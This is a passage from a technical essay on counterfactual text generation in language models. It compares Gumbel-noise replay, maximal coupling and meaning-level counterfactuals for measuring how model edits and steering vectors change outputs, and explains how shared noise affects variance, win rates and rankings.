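*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* compares the two rules on real text. The researchers had Llama 3 8B-Instruct answer 2,000 questions people had asked chatbots. In each answer, they replaced one randomly chosen token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half. They regenerated everything after each replacement, with either the original noise or fresh noise, and measured the normalized edit distance between the new continuation and the original.

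Reusing the noise brought the new text closer to the original under both sampling rules, and more so with Gumbel noise than with inverse-CDF sampling. This ranking held across the temperatures tested. So sharing random numbers helps even with inverse-CDF sampling, which can violate stability, but the size of the measured change depends on the rule.

The experiment changed a word but not the model, so we can't infer from it how much the two rules would differ for an edit or a steering vector. The difference could be large, because an intervention that slightly changes thousands of logits moves almost every boundary between segments a little, and the shifts add up along the line. Nobody has repeated the Wikipedia test with inverse-CDF sampling, but I expect the distances would be larger.

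### Maximal coupling

If the aim is to change as few texts as possible, we can build the pairing around that aim. A maximal coupling makes two models agree as often as their probabilities allow. For a single token, it works like this:

1. Draw a token from the original model.
2. Keep it with probability min(1, q/p), where p and q are its old and new probabilities.
3. Otherwise, draw a replacement from the tokens that became likelier, in proportion to how much probability each gained.

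In the three-token example, this procedure keeps token 1 five times out of six and otherwise replaces it with token 2. It always keeps tokens 2 and 3. The models disagree in 10% of draws, which equals the total variation distance and is therefore the minimum. The procedure also satisfies stability, because every replacement swaps a token that became less likely for one that became more likely.

Models disagree slightly more often with Gumbel noise than with a maximal coupling, because all models share one table of Gumbel noise, whereas a maximal coupling is built for one particular pair. Take three models that each split their probability equally between two of three tokens: the first between 1 and 2, the second between 1 and 3, and the third between 2 and 3. Any two of them could agree half the time under a maximal coupling. But if the first two agree, they have both picked token 1, which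 the third can't pick. At most one pair can therefore agree in any draw, so the agreement rate averaged over the three pairs is at most a third, which is the rate Gumbel noise achieves.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, apply maximal coupling to whole responses. They wanted to compare versions of a model during training without paying a judge to score every answer. If two versions give the same answer, its score cancels out of the difference between them, so nobody needs to know it. Their method draws a response from the base model and copies it to the new model with probability

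min(1, p_new(response) / p_base(response))

If the sampler doesn't copy the base model's response, it draws a new one from the residual, which contains only responses that the new model gives more often than the base model does. On three training runs of a small Qwen model, this sampler, combined with a method for skipping scores that cancel, needed 46 to 51% less generation and judging to reach the same precision.

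For off-target changes, whole-response coupling would measure the smallest share of texts that any pairing could change, which can be far below the share that changes with Gumbel noise. Suppose the probabilities of three possible tokens shift from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at each of 25 positions, whatever the preceding text. Then 94% of the texts change with Gumbel noise, compared with about 40% with whole-response coupling.

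The gap arises because gains and losses in token probability cancel over a whole text. Suppose a text has 14 of token 1, nine of token 2 and two of token 3. Each token 1 multiplies the text's probability by 5/6, and each token 2 multiplies it by 4/3. The product is 1.04, so the text has become slightly likelier and whole-response coupling always keeps it. Gumbel noise acts on each position separately and can replace the token at 16 of the 25 positions, so the text stays intact only 6% of the time.

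This would probably narrow the gap between MEMIT and steering. If an edit made the original continuation almost impossible for one prompt in five and had no effect on the others, about 20% of texts would change under either pairing. A steering vector that shifts every token a little, as in the example above, would change 40% of texts instead of 94%. Steering would then change twice as many texts as the edit, instead of nearly five times as many.

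The drawback is that the changed pairs are much less informative to read. A replacement from the residual answers the same prompt as the text it replaces but is otherwise unrelated to it. The first word that differs is therefore uninformative, and so is the edit distance, which is zero for copied texts and about as high as between two independent samples for the rest. With this coupling, the koala edit might still have produced a text about a moth in Switzerland, but not as a rewritten version of the text about the moth in Mexico. A collection of residual texts would be useful in another way, because the edit made each of them more likely.

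One way to draw from the residual is to sample from the new model repeatedly and accept each text with probability 1 − p_base/p_new when that is positive. If the total variation distance is 1%, each replacement takes 100 attempts on average, but only one text in a hundred needs replacing, so the average is only one extra sample per text. The attempts are spread very unevenly across texts, and Zhang and colleagues limit the number per draw and record a draw as incomplete if it reaches the limit.

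### Measurements that depend on the pairing

Corvelo Benz and colleagues worked out which comparisons between models depend on shared noise. Let R and R′ be the scores of two models on the same prompt, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Sharing the noise doesn't affect the average of R − R′, because each model's average score depends on that model alone. It does affect how much the difference varies from sample to sample:

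Var(independent) = Var(shared) + 2 Cov(R, R′)

Here Cov(R, R′) is the covariance of the two scores when the models share their noise. It is positive if the models tend to be right and wrong on the same draws.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the models answer correctly 60% and 62% of the time. With separate noise, the variance of the difference is 0.476. With shared noise and a stable rule, the better model is right whenever the other one is, so the scores differ in only 2% of draws and the variance falls to 0.020. Shared noise therefore needs about a twenty-fourth as many samples for the same precision.

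The savings are smaller in practice. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples for the same error when they compared Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters on university computer science questions. The 75% saving came from models that were much more alike. When the models are very different, their scores are nearly uncorrelated and sharing the noise saves almost nothing. An edited model usually resembles its original closely, so the savings for edits should be near the high end of this range.

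Sharing the noise does change win rates, however, because a judge picks the better of two responses, one from each model, and the result depends on which responses are paired. In the example with 60% and 62%, the better model wins 24.8% of comparisons and loses 22.8% when the noise is separate. When the noise is shared, it wins 2% and loses none, though the gap between wins and losses is still two points.

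With three or more models, even the ranking can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts:

| | Correct on prompt 1 | Correct on prompt 2 | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Model B | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Model C | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model A ranks last with separate noise and first with shared noise. It has the highest average accuracy (70%, against 69% and 69.5%), so shared noise gives the more sensible ranking here.

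They found a milder version of this with real models. GPT-4o judged six Llama models' answers to 500 questions. The models included an eight-billion-parameter model and a copy with weights compressed to 8-bit numbers. These two were statistically tied for first place with separate noise, but the uncompressed model alone ranked first when the noise was shared.

Edit distance, shared prefix length, embedding similarity and the share of texts that change all compare paired texts, as a win rate does, so they depend on how the pairs share noise. The 10 to 15% edit distance for MEMIT therefore depends on the Gumbel rule as well as the two models, and another correct rule would give a different number. The 54.6% of Louvre texts whose counterfactuals moved the museum to Rome also depends on the rule, because the researchers selected originals that mentioned Paris. By contrast, the share of fresh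 samples from the edited model that place the Louvre in Rome depends only on that model.

Some conclusions hold under any of these rules. If an intervention changed no probabilities, every rule that shares its noise would return the original text, so a changed text shows that the probabilities moved (rounding aside). Large differences between interventions are also fairly reliable at the level of single tokens. Gumbel noise produces disagreements at most twice as often as the minimum possible, so if one intervention moves more than twice as much probability as another at a given position, Gumbel noise will rank them correctly there.

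### Adjusting the influence of the noise

The adjustable factor β, by which McNichols and colleagues multiply the replayed noise G, turns the strength of the noise into a setting:

next token = argmax_w [ℓ(w) + β G(w)]

At β = 1 this is ordinary replay, and at β = 0 it is greedy decoding. Dividing the bracketed sum by β doesn't change which token is selected, so setting β to 0.1 is the same as replaying the noise at a temperature of 0.1.

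They tried values from 0.001 to 1 on pupils' summaries. Higher values kept the rewrite closer to the original but made it less likely to earn the requested mark. This is a sensible control for a writing tool, where the user wants to balance the two.

Setting β below 1 would be a bad control for measuring side effects, because even an unchanged model then fails to reproduce its own text. In the earlier worked example, the recovered noise was 0.961 for token 1 and 1.704 for token 2, which was just enough for token 2 to be chosen. At β = 0.1 the totals are −0.415 and −1.034, so token 1 is chosen without any intervention. The rewritten texts also no longer follow the new model's ordinary distribution, so this isn't a coupling.

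Over a whole paragraph, the recovered noise preserves little of the text unless something else keeps the two versions aligned. In one of their tests, which used β = 1 and a model without extra training, rewrites had a similarity of 0.612 to the original when the prompt included the pupil's summary, but only 0.331 when it didn't. The lower figure is close to the 0.314 they got by asking the model for a minimal edit with no replayed noise.

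### Wording and meaning

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object to replaying noise token by token. Recovered noise favours the tokens that appeared in the original text, even if they mean something different in the new one. In their example, a player in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. When the bear is replaced with a lion, the replayed noise again favours option 2, but that option is now to face the lion, so the change in the order of the options turns a cautious player into a reckless one.

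One proposed method shares the noise at the level of meaning. It sorts the original text into a category, such as "cautious" or "journalist", and infers the noise behind that category. It then works out which category the changed model or prompt would have produced with the same noise, and draws a text from that category. This only requires samples from the model, so it also works when the logits are unavailable.

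One test repeats the gender steering of GPT2-XL with MiMiC, using 250 biographies. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level noise and 4% with the paper's method, and the mix of pronouns was similar. When another language model chose the categories instead, the figures were 38% and 12%.

These results make a changed profession in a paired string harder to interpret. Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals, taken together, follow the steered model's ordinary distribution, and the same is true of Gumbel pairs. Both methods should therefore produce the same overall mix of professions, so most of the gap between 40% and 4% must come from the pairing. If half of the biographies describe journalists and half describe lawyers, both before and after steering, token-level pairs can still match many journalists with lawyers, and equally many lawyers with journalists,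 because the texts diverge before they mention a job. A reader who sees one such pair might wrongly conclude that steering affects which professions the model writes about.

A shift in one direction is better evidence, because the choice of pairing can't produce an overall change such as more nurses and fewer surgeons in the steered biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues report a shift of this kind, towards stereotypically female fields. Comparing the overall mix of fields in texts from the two models would check their claim.

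Pona and colleagues' figures depend on a classifier that makes mistakes. In one example they print, the original describes a reporter, and the token-level version describes someone with a law degree who is now managing editor of a weekly column. The classifier labels this person an attorney, though "journalist" seems at least as good. The version from their method describes a journalist, but a different one at a different organisation, and the text shares almost nothing with the original after the first few words.

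The objection about menus is also weaker for edits and steering vectors than for changed prompts, because an edited or steered model continues the same prompt. The noise can favour a word that no longer fits, but only after the first changed token.

Sharing noise at the level of meaning has the same weakness for finding side effects as a fixed list of facts or behaviours, because someone has to choose the categories in advance. It also keeps the chosen category unchanged wherever it can, so it tends to hide individual changes in that category.
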